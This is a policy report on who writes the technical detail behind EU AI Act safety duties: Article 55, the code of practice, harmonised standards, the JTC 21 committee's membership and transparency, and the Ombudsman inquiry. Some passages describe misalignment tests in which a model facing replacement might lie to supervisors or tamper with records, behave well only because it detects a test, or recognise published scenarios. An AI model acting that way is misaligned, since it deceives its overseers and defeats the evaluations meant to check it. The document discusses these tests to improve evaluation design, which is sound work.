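# Who writes the technical detail of AI safety requirements, and with what expertise

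## How does a technical document become a legal requirement?

Laws on AI safety contain very little technical detail. A legislature usually states a duty in a sentence or two, such as a duty to test a model or to keep its risks low, and leaves others to decide what the tests are and what counts as passing. Some of these people sit on standards committees or draft codes of practice. Others work for government agencies, or for the AI companies that have to obey the law. What they write ranges from text that courts treat as part of the law to text that companies are free to ignore.

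The European Union has left the fullest public record of this process. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies in stages that run to August 2028. Much of the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini, and places extra safety duties on providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls *models with systemic risk*. Roughly, a systemic risk is one that comes from a model's unusually strong capabilities, could seriously affect public health, security or society as a whole, and can spread widely as other businesses build on the model.

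### What one sentence of law leaves open

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025. One clause requires providers of these models (usually the companies that developed them) to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Neighbouring clauses require providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but none of the clauses specifies a particular test.

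A company that wants to comply first has to choose its tests, and AI developers use at least two quite different kinds. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* measures whether a model could give serious help with harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. Testers might put the model in a replica of a company's network, tell it to break in and steal a file, and record how far it gets. A *misalignment evaluation* checks whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them. Testers might give the model an ordinary office job, let it come across an email saying that a newer model will replace it tomorrow, and watch whether it lies to its supervisor or tampers with the records. Article 55 mentions neither, and a company that ran only the break-in test could argue that it had complied.

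Test results also depend on how much effort the testers make. A model that fails to break in on the first attempt may succeed on the fiftieth, or with better tools or extra training in hacking. Testers who stop early get a reassuring result that is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get out of the same model. The phrase "state of the art" presumably rules out the laziest testing, but it doesn't specify how many attempts, how many hours or how large a budget is required.

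The Act sets no pass mark either, so it is unclear whether getting into the replica network in one run out of twenty is acceptable. Misalignment test results are even harder to judge, because a model that behaves well may have detected that it is being tested. The clause also does not specify who does the testing. The duty falls on the provider, which can hire an external evaluator (a person or body outside the company) or use its own staff.

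### The documents that fill the gap

Several kinds of document can answer these questions, and they differ mainly in what happens to a company that follows them, or doesn't.

| Document | Who writes it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Committees of the European standards bodies, at the European Commission's request | Once the Commission cites it, authorities must presume that a company following it complies with the duties it covers |
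| Common specifications | The Commission, as a fallback when standards fail | The same presumption |
| Code of practice | Independent experts whom the Commission's AI Office appoints, with comments from companies and others | Voluntary; a signatory can use it to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption |
| Official guidelines | The Commission | Not binding; they show how the Commission reads the Act and means to enforce it |
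| Agency guidance | Government agencies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Voluntary, unless a statute, contract or regulator makes it count |
| Company safety framework | The company itself | None on its own; a law or code can oblige a company to write one and keep to it |

The code of practice of July 2025 is currently the most important document for models with systemic risk. Article 55 allows providers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Providers that follow neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

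EU legislators have since made the code's limited legal status explicit. In July 2026 they amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and granting no presumption of conformity. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act (a binding decision that the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law) and give it "general validity within the Union". The original Act did not specify what that validity would entail. The Commission now only assesses whether a code covers the legal duties and publishes the result. Under *Article 56* of the EU AI Act, it can still write common rules itself if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

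A voluntary code with weak legal force can still put fairly strong pressure on companies to sign. The Commission has said it will generally place more trust in signatories and focus on checking whether they keep their commitments, while companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

Guidelines work in a similar way. According to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a summary from the Sorbonne's AI centre, the Commission's guidelines are not legally binding but guide enforcement. They mostly cover who is subject to the Act and when. For example, the European Commission explains in its questions and answers that a business that adapts someone else's model can use the guidelines to work out whether it has become a provider itself.

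### The European route from request to presumption

Harmonised standards have the strongest effect of any document that people outside government write, and the route by which they get it is much older than AI. Since 1985, under a policy known as the New Approach, EU legislators have put only "essential requirements" into product laws and left the technical definitions to private standards organisations. The case note *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* describes those organisations as made up of experts and representatives of business. The method has covered toys and building materials, among much else. It goes like this:

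1. Legislators write the essential requirement. The AI Act says, for example, that high-risk systems must be accurate and robust, and gives no figures.
2. The Commission issues a *standardisation request*, a formal decision that tells the standards bodies which legal requirements to cover and by when. Three bodies qualify, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and they can decline.
3. A technical committee drafts the standard by consensus. For AI this is JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021.
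4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and against its own request.
5. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Lawyers call this *citation*.
6. From then on, companies that follow the standard enjoy the *presumption of conformity*.

A standard can also lose its status after the Commission has cited it. If the European Parliament or a member state objects that the standard falls short of the essential requirements, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

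Ordinarily, a company must be able to show that its product meets the law. The European Commission's FAQ on AI standards explains that if a company follows a cited standard, it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means public authorities have to prove that the product does not conform. An annex maps the legal requirements to the clauses of the standard. Companies can use their own methods instead, but they must then show that those methods meet the requirements, which most would presumably prefer to avoid.

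The European Commission has limited control over the technical content of standards. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it said that seven of its officials are registered as observers and counsellors in JTC 21. They attend meetings, explain the law and flag problems early, but they do not draft the standards. In February 2025, about a dozen officials read and commented on all the draft AI standards. CEN and CENELEC must also report on progress every six months. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere in the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and matches the legal requirements. It can therefore reject a standard but not rewrite it, and the committee decides which tests to use and how demanding to make them.

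So far this route has produced little for AI and nothing for Article 55. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, was published in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. A published standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed and cited it. Legislators gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

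For general-purpose models, the Commission had not issued a request by that date, although *Article 40* of the EU AI Act requires it to request standards "without undue delay", including, "as applicable", for these models. Without a request, the Commission also cannot write common specifications instead, because *Article 41* allows them only after it has asked for a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. Article 55 requires providers to use "standardised protocols", but the Commission has not yet asked any European standards body to write them.

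### Two rulings, on crushed rock and on toys

The European Court of Justice's main ruling on whether a harmonised standard is law, or a private document useful in dealing with the law, came from a construction dispute. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, on a layer of crushed rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. Cracks spread through the floors and ceilings until nobody could use the building, and the repairs cost €1.5 million. Ireland's High Court blamed pyrite in the rock and found that the material did not meet the Irish version of a harmonised European standard, in particular on sulphur. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the European court whether it had the power to interpret such a standard.

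In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the European Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard cited by the Commission "forms part of EU law", because authorities use its provisions to decide whether a product is presumed to comply with the law. The standard has this status even though a private organisation wrote it, since the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work and controls citation. The status also holds even though manufacturers may prove compliance by other means. The Court added that member states may not impose extra requirements on products that meet the standard.

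But the Court also held that the standard, which governs access to the market, did not bind the Irish courts on how or when someone suing for breach of contract may prove that the rock was defective.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) reads it narrowly, as a statement only about the Court's jurisdiction to answer questions from national courts. But in March 2024, in a case brought by the non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, the Court annulled the Commission's refusal to hand over four harmonised standards. According to IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024), a case-law database summary, the Court held that the standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, so there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. This is hard to reconcile with the narrow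 reading, because the Court relied on the same proposition in a dispute about access to documents, not jurisdiction.

The standards bodies, which sell their standards, saw the ruling as a limited defeat. In *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), issued on the day of the judgment, CEN and CENELEC stressed that the Court had left their copyright intact. Both cases concerned finished standards. It is still disputed whether the same principles apply to the drafting process, including the minutes of meetings and the names of participants' employers. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argued in its complaint to the Ombudsman that they do. In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process, but called standardisation "a private, independently operating activity".

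The rock standard also shows how much a mature standard can settle. It named the property to measure (total sulphur), the laboratory method for measuring it and a table of maximum values. In its request, the Commission had told the committee to refer, in general, to only one test method for each characteristic. The laboratory method came from a separate standard that CEN had adopted without a request from the Commission, so a test can acquire legal weight just because a harmonised standard refers to it.

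AI standards will probably look different for some time. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, doubts that standards can prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It expects them mainly to regulate how providers choose their metrics and show that they are appropriate. Thresholds for a tendency to deceive would probably be harder to set, because that tendency is harder to measure than accuracy.

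### "Shall", "should" and "may"

Only some sentences in a cited standard are requirements. Standards writers separate *normative* text, which a company must follow to claim conformity, from *informative* text, which only explains or advises. Notes, examples and many annexes are informative. Within the normative clauses, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission.

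If a future standard for general-purpose models includes the clause "the provider shall test whether the model attempts to deceive its operators", a company that skips the test cannot claim to meet the standard. If "shall" is replaced with "should", the company can skip the test and still claim conformity. With "may", the clause only confirms that the test is allowed. Moving the sentence to an informative annex has much the same effect as weakening the verb. The JRC brief warns that a document consisting entirely of guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity.

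The labels can mislead. In the rock standard, the annex that listed which clauses conferred the presumption of conformity was marked "informative". The annex only identified those clauses, and the legal force came from the EU directive on construction products and the Commission's citation of the standard.

A standard's coverage matters as well as its verbs, because Article 40 grants the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". If a standard left out misalignment testing entirely, the presumption would not extend to it, and a provider would still have to satisfy the AI Office in some other way. If the standard instead required that the provider "shall document its approach to misalignment testing", a two-page memo might be enough to comply. The provider could then claim the presumption, and the authorities would have to prove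 that the memo was inadequate. For anyone who wants serious misalignment tests, a vague requirement could therefore be worse than none. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard with such a clause, provided that its reviewers know enough about misalignment testing to see the problem.

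## Who sits on the committee that writes Europe's AI standards?

JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, so far has a mandate only for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. If the Commission also requested standards for models with systemic risk, JTC 21 would probably write them, and many of the people who now decide how to test for bias would also be responsible for deception tests.

A committee on crushed rock has to agree on how to measure sulphur and how much to allow. JTC 21 also has to deal with questions that engineers can't settle by measurement, such as how much bias a hiring system may show. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry into how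 the Commission oversees the committee's work. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that interviewed people involved in the work, doubts that technical standards can answer the legal and political questions that the Act leaves open.

### How people join

Most members join through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany, AFNOR in France or BSI in Britain, which takes part despite Brexit. Suppose a university researcher in Lyon wants to work on the bias standard. She or her university joins AFNOR and pays its membership fee. She then joins AFNOR's "mirror committee", the national group that follows JTC 21 and agrees on French positions, and asks AFNOR to nominate her as an expert. In a JTC 21 working group she speaks for herself and her employer, but when the full committee votes, AFNOR's delegation votes on France's behalf.

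Each national standards body sets its own membership fee. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes some standards organisations' fees as steep but gives no amounts. A multinational can easily afford them, and if it has offices in several countries it can join several national bodies. Experts also usually pay for their own travel and hotels. One expert from a non-profit told the campaign group that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

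In January 2025, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. More than 160 people attended the committee's plenary meeting in Stavanger, Norway, that May, in person or online, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). But an officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards.

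The committee has five working groups. Working Group 1 advises on strategy and hosts a forum on the technical coherence of the standards and a task group on inclusiveness. Working Group 2, on "operational aspects", drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a system meets the law). In autumn 2024 Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, published a dashboard listing several dozen pieces of work in all, from AI terminology to managing bias.

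The Commission's seven observers have no vote. Five work in the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance. The other two, who cover cybersecurity and the coordination of digital standards, are less active. The compliance unit will also help assess the finished standards, along with another AI Office unit and the Joint Research Centre. For earlier product laws, the Commission often relied on outside consultants to assess standards, including Ernst & Young. Ernst & Young has people on JTC 21, but the Commission confirmed to Corporate Europe Observatory that the firm would not assess the AI standards.

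Using its own staff avoids that conflict of interest, but it also means that some of the officials who judge a standard will have spent years advising the people who wrote it. They should be able to spot a weak clause early, though they may find it awkward to reject a text they helped steer. They did find problems when they reviewed the drafts in February 2025, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

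### Seats for small firms, consumers, the environment and workers

EU law gives four interests a place in standards work that doesn't depend on a national body. The 2012 regulation on European standardisation lists the criteria for these organisations in its third annex, so people in the field call them "Annex III organisations". The EU pays much of their costs. The European Commission gave the Ombudsman these details of their grants and their roles:

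| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Convenes Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group; co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group; active in several working groups |

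The grants cover these groups' standards work on every kind of product, so the amount they spend on AI must be smaller. ETUC's grant probably pays for only a few staff. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending the meetings and pulling together everyone's feedback is a full-time job.

A Commission evaluation from June 2025 found that EU funding mostly offsets the groups' costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory reports that it often falls short. Both could be right, since a grant can cover all of a small group's current work and still be too small for it to follow most of the drafts. The Commission also acknowledges that the groups struggle with the time and cost of the work and a lack of standardisation skills.

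None of the four has a vote, but they hold some useful posts. The convenor of a working group runs its meetings and judges when it has reached consensus, and SBS, which represents small businesses, convenes the group responsible for the quality management standard. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that this standard became the first under the AI Act to gain legal effect when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the standard's editor in JTC 21, who looks after the text, was a Microsoft employee in January 2025.

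Other civil society groups take part without Annex III status. They include 5Rights, which works on children's rights online; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that examines algorithms for bias. No Annex III organisation exists to represent people worried about catastrophic risks from AI, so an AI safety group has to join another way, usually through a national body.

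*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), proposes letting the Commission name extra civil society organisations in each standardisation request and giving them free, direct access to the work. BEUC also wants stakeholder organisations to have the right to chair technical committees.

### Two counts with opposite results

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to identify the members of JTC 21 by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It added people whom other users described as members, and a few more from conference biographies and similar pages. This produced 143 names.

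| Where they work | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Not specified | 29 | 20% |

The group combined companies and consultancies and concluded that corporate interests hold 55% of the seats. It didn't say where the other 29 people work, though presumably many are public officials, staff of standards bodies or independent experts.

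More than half of the company representatives work for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most of the European firms have one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each, Amazon had two and Google at least one.

In its January 2025 response, the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and added that technical standards need industry's input. In February 2026, however, it told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. It based this on a questionnaire that the inclusiveness task group launched on 14 March 2025, which covered members' nationality, gender and the interests they represent.

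The gap between the campaigners' report and the questionnaire is more likely to come from how each counted consultants than from a change in membership, since the two were only about two months apart. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies because they don't have to disclose publicly who pays them, but a consultant answering the questionnaire could reasonably tick "independent". If all 29 unspecified people work outside industry, the campaigners' sample has 78 people from companies and consultancies and 65 from elsewhere. Counting seven of the 24 consultants as independent would give people outside industry a majority of 72 to 71. Delegates from SBS are also hard to classify, because they represent businesses but sit on the committee as a publicly funded stakeholder group.

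The questionnaire could also mislead if some groups of members were more likely to respond. Suppose the committee has 200 members, 110 of them from industry. If 40% of the industry members and 60% of the others respond, the results will contain 44 people from industry and 54 from elsewhere, and industry will look like a minority. A skew like this is plausible, because a trade union representative chairs the task group that ran the survey and civil society members probably care more about its subject. The Commission gave the Ombudsman no response rate and no breakdown of the figure.

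LinkedIn has biases too. Consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise that they help write the AI Act's standards, since it may bring in clients. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such a bias, which seems too confident. Several insiders told the group that its list looked accurate, but the group could not confirm every name, and the list missed at least 57 of the 200 or more registered experts.

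A few national bodies publish the membership of their mirror committees, and these lists don't depend on members advertising themselves or answering a survey. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry makes up more than half of the French committee and civil society 4%. In Britain, industry also has more than half of the 89 seats, and civil society has two. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members come from industry. These committees only feed into JTC 21, and the people they send could have a different balance, but the figures make it less likely that industry is a small minority there. Company employees are probably the largest single group on JTC 21 but not a majority, and whether industry has more than half depends on whether consultants are counted as part of it.

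Outsiders can't check this because the questionnaire's results and the membership list are on an online platform that requires a login, and the list only shows which national body appointed each expert. The Commission says it has no official statistics either. Neither count covers what members know, so an "academic" in these figures could be a lawyer, a statistician or someone who studies deception in language models.

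### What members may say in public

CEN and CENELEC restrict both the sharing of documents and discussion of the work. Under their internal regulations, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work. Experts also assign CEN and CENELEC the right to exploit their contributions, although they may keep using their own material if this doesn't harm the joint product. In December 2025 ETUC wrote in its newsletter, which exists partly to inform the public, that all ongoing projects were subject to confidentiality requirements, and referred readers to their national standards body for details.

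A code of conduct, presented at the start of each meeting, limits what participants can reveal about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted it as committing them to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The full clause is narrower. It applies when someone uses information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with the other person's consent. Under that wording, a member could describe an argument she heard as long as she didn't reveal who made it, and the clause doesn't obviously stop her from saying who is on the committee. Some members read the rules more strictly. One told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were so broad that "I cannot even discuss who is on the committee".

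Anyone can see a draft once the standards bodies open it for public comment, a stage called the public enquiry. A draft on bias reached this stage in October 2026, according to Napolitano. The public can't see how the draft changed before then. If an early version required a test and the published draft only recommends it, an outsider won't know who asked for the change or why. The Commission responds that anyone interested can join a national body and take part, which gives them access to the minutes but also binds them to the confidentiality rules.

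Five officials from the Commission's compliance unit and a few of their colleagues can log in to the platform. But when Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations and for one working group's agendas and minutes, the Commission replied that it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations. It apparently doesn't count being able to read a file on someone else's platform as holding it. The campaigners did not ask the Commission to review that answer, so nobody has tested it.

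### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It pointed to the rules for the Commission's expert groups, which advise on new laws and policies, as a model. The Commission has around 660 of these groups, listed in a public register, and common rules from 2016 govern how they work.

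Anjinho opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025 with thirteen questions and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. The Commission had earlier said that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. She challenged this statement, which she found hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings.

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after drafting. It would not accept the expert-group rules, for several reasons:

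- Expert groups help the Commission to prepare laws and policies, whereas standards committees do a different kind of work.
- Experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applied to JTC 21, this would shut out companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of technical expertise.
- Publishing members' names or the committee's documents could affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards, and someone would first have to assess by how much.
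- CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, and their organisation and procedures are their own affair.

The Commission's second reason, the loss of expertise, is a strong argument against banning members with conflicts of interest, because a committee without anyone who builds AI would probably write poor AI standards. It is a much weaker argument against disclosure. A Microsoft engineer can disclose her employer, and a consultant his clients, without leaving the committee. The complaint asked for this kind of openness as well as better balance, and the Commission's objection doesn't address the request for openness.

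The Commission's case against disclosure was mainly legal. A standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so in its view the ruling on the toy standards does not cover drafts, and never covers minutes or experts' contributions. The Commission argued that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, so it must refuse unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. At the time, it had not cited any standards under the AI Act. The quality management standard now has legal effect, so the ruling covers its text, but the Commission's reasoning would still prevent disclosure of the records of how members wrote it.

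Anjinho was not fully satisfied. She wrote on 30 April 2026 that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and participant lists (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She asked for a meeting to discuss, among other things, whether the Commission had legal tools to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

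Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the official summary, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. But she also encouraged it to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and suggested how. The title of her press release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), mentions only the request for transparency.

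The Ombudsman cleared the Commission of mishandling its own job but didn't settle whether JTC 21 is balanced. She has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are not EU institutions, and her suggestions don't bind the Commission. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one. EU legislators could go further than the Ombudsman and use the new regulation to require standards bodies to publish who their experts work for.

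## How do the committee's rules shape its standards?

A European AI standard must pass through a working group, a public enquiry, a vote of national standards bodies and a review by the Commission before it has any legal effect. Different people can change or block the text at each stage. The first AI Act standard to complete all four stages was EN 18286, on how providers of high-risk AI systems should organise their quality management. It covers who is responsible for what, how the company checks its own work and which records it keeps.

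### One standard from proposal to citation

Work on a standard starts with a proposal for a new work item, which sets the title and scope. JTC 21's national members approve the proposal, and the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC, which oversees all their standards work, registers it. The members can keep a subject out by setting a narrow scope. They had little to decide for EN 18286, because the Commission had asked for a standard on quality management.

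Working Group 2 then wrote the draft. In a typical working group, the convenor calls for contributions, experts send in text and an editor merges it. Any expert can propose a requirement or object to one. The group decides by consensus, which in standards work means that no important interest keeps up a serious objection, not that everyone agrees. This favours people with the time to keep objecting. Experts can also ask the group to reopen a point it has settled. In November 2025, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) described Working Group 2 going through such "reconsideration requests" on the risk management standard clause by clause. On 14 October 2025, the group agreed unanimously on EN 18286.

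The draft was then open for public enquiry until 22 January 2026. During an enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments from anyone interested and vote on the draft. The working group then normally decides which comments to accept. The enquiry is the last stage at which an outsider can get a requirement added or removed.

The national members of 34 countries then accept or reject the finished text in a formal vote. Seven of these countries, including Britain and Türkiye, are outside the EU. CEN and CENELEC weight the votes, so Germany's counts for more than Malta's. Members can no longer rewrite requirements by then, and neither companies nor the four publicly funded stakeholder groups can vote. If the members approve the text, CEN and CENELEC ratify it, and every national member must adopt it unaltered as a national standard.

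CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the approval of EN 18286 to June 2026, and publication followed in July. The Commission made the last decision. It can refuse to cite a standard but can't add to it. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the citation took effect on 14 October 2026, exactly a year after the working group agreed on its draft.

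The standard contains little about testing, judging by the enquiry draft's opening pages and contents list in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft is about 55 pages long, and the clause on verification and validation (checking that the AI system works as it should) takes up roughly one. This is partly by design, since Article 17 of the AI Act requires only a quality management system, and other standards will cover topics such as accuracy and robustness. The draft's procedures for consulting people about their fundamental rights are in an informative annex, so a company could ignore them and still claim conformity, though the main clauses may require some other form of consultation.

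### What the Commission asked for

JTC 21 can write standards on almost any AI topic, but only those that the European Commission has requested can give a presumption of conformity. The current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), replaced the first one from May 2023. It lists ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said the request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, but the decision also includes Article 9, on risk management.

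All ten areas concern high-risk AI systems. The request doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so it gives JTC 21 no reason to write evaluations for dangerous capabilities or misalignment.

The request also requires the standards to include, where applicable, testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". Each standard must state which legal requirements it doesn't cover. A clause that only points to another standard can't claim to cover the legal requirements dealt with there, and the drafters should avoid chains of such references. These limits on references make it harder for a standard to bring in a test by reference, as the crushed rock standard did with its method for measuring sulphur.

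The request's definition of "state of the art" could matter most for AI safety. The request defines the phrase as technical capability that experts accept as good practice, which does not necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage". This is reasonable for a hiring tool, whose provider needs reliable methods. But Article 55 uses the same phrase for the tests that providers must run on models with systemic risk. If the Commission copied the definition into a request for those models, a committee could leave out most misalignment evaluations as too experimental, even though AI developers already run them. The committee might also have no one qualified to argue for including them, since the current request tells CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise only in fundamental rights and data protection.

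By late October 2026, the Commission had still not requested a standard for general-purpose models. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported that it wanted to test the code of practice first. There is a good case for waiting, because tests for these models change quickly and a standard is slow to revise. But almost three and a half years passed between the Commission's first request for AI standards and its first citation. At that pace, a request issued in January 2027 would lead to a cited standard in mid-2030. JTC 21 might go faster the second time, particularly if it started from the code, but the models would probably still change a great deal before it finished.

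Members of JTC 21 could in principle start on such a standard without a request, as standards bodies often do when businesses want one. But on 30 September 2025, according to ETUC, the Technical Board postponed the registration of any proposal not directly linked to the Commission's request. The postponement lasts until the enquiry on the requested standards is over and the responsible working group has dealt with the comments. Most of the drafts had probably not reached that point in autumn 2026. A group that wanted JTC 21 to work on deception tests would therefore have to wait for the committee to finish its work on high-risk systems, or persuade the Commission to request a standard for the tests.

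### The shortcut of October 2025

The standards bodies told the Commission in September 2024 that the work was seriously behind schedule. In June 2025 the Commission responded with a request that gave them ten weeks to finish and required progress reports every three months instead of every six. The updated work plan was due two months after the Commission notified them of the request, which could have been about a week before the standards were due. The committee missed the deadline for the standards, which nobody can have expected it to meet.

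In mid-October 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, with the aim of having the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes:

- A small drafting group, made up of experts already active in JTC 21, would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then get them "for information and final comments".
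- If the enquiry on a draft had a positive result, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with the comments from the enquiry in the next version.

ETUC reported in its newsletter that some experts in the working groups had expressed concerns, and that the chair of JTC 21 had prepared an implementation plan to take them into account. The newsletter doesn't specify the concerns, but some are easy to guess. A handful of colleagues may rewrite a clause that an expert has spent two years arguing over, leaving the expert little time to object. A small group may well also be less balanced than the full committee, because companies can spare someone for a few months of intensive drafting more easily than charities can.

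CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. It said the boards had consulted the publicly funded stakeholder groups, that the drafting group would only help with the technical work, and that every draft would still go to its working group and then to an enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders.

This defence is fair on secrecy, since outsiders see the draft at the same stage as before, but weaker on influence. Suppose a consumer group finds during the enquiry that a key test is only a recommendation. Under the ordinary procedure, it can try to persuade the working group to change "should" to "shall" before publication. Under the shortcut, its comment must wait for the next version unless enough national standards bodies vote against the whole draft. They may be reluctant to do that when the Commission is pressing for delivery, as it did at JTC 21's plenary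 in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. If the Commission cited the first version in the meantime, the weak clause would have legal effect until JTC 21 revised the standard and the Commission cited the new version, which could take years.

The members probably didn't skip the formal vote on EN 18286. iTeh Standards records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, almost five months after the enquiry ended. The scope also seems to have changed after the enquiry. The draft covered the "maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system, while the later description drops "improvement" and adds that the standard is mainly for organisations that provide high-risk systems. If the members had skipped the vote, changes like these should have waited for the next version. Later drafts are under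 more pressure, so they are more likely to be published as they stand after the enquiry.

### How the Commission judges a standard

The officials who assess a finished AI standard use a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC agreed on, originally for outside consultants. The European Commission described its main criteria to the Ombudsman:

- The requirements should be consistent with EU law and should not interpret it or repeat it unsuitably.
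- The text should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests should be reproducible and appropriate, so that a company can show compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
- Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the company's competence or resources.

The officials had already used the checklist in their February 2025 review of the drafts. Apart from the level of detail, they found problems with the standards' structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The European Commission said the review had helped JTC 21's experts understand what it expected. Such feedback is probably the Commission's most effective way of influencing the content, because it can't write a clause itself but can tell the committee well in advance that it won't cite a standard that lacks one it wants.

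These criteria suit a test for bias or accuracy better than a test for deception. Suppose a standard described the office test from the first section, in which a model comes across an email about its replacement, and printed the email in full. The test would be reproducible, because two laboratories could run it and get similar results. But developers could train their models on the published email, and a model could learn to recognise it, so a good result would mean little. If the standard instead told testers to invent their own scenarios, the results would be more informative but would vary between laboratories. A committee could probably find a compromise, such as having an independent body hold a secret set of scenarios, but only if it had members who knew about the problem.

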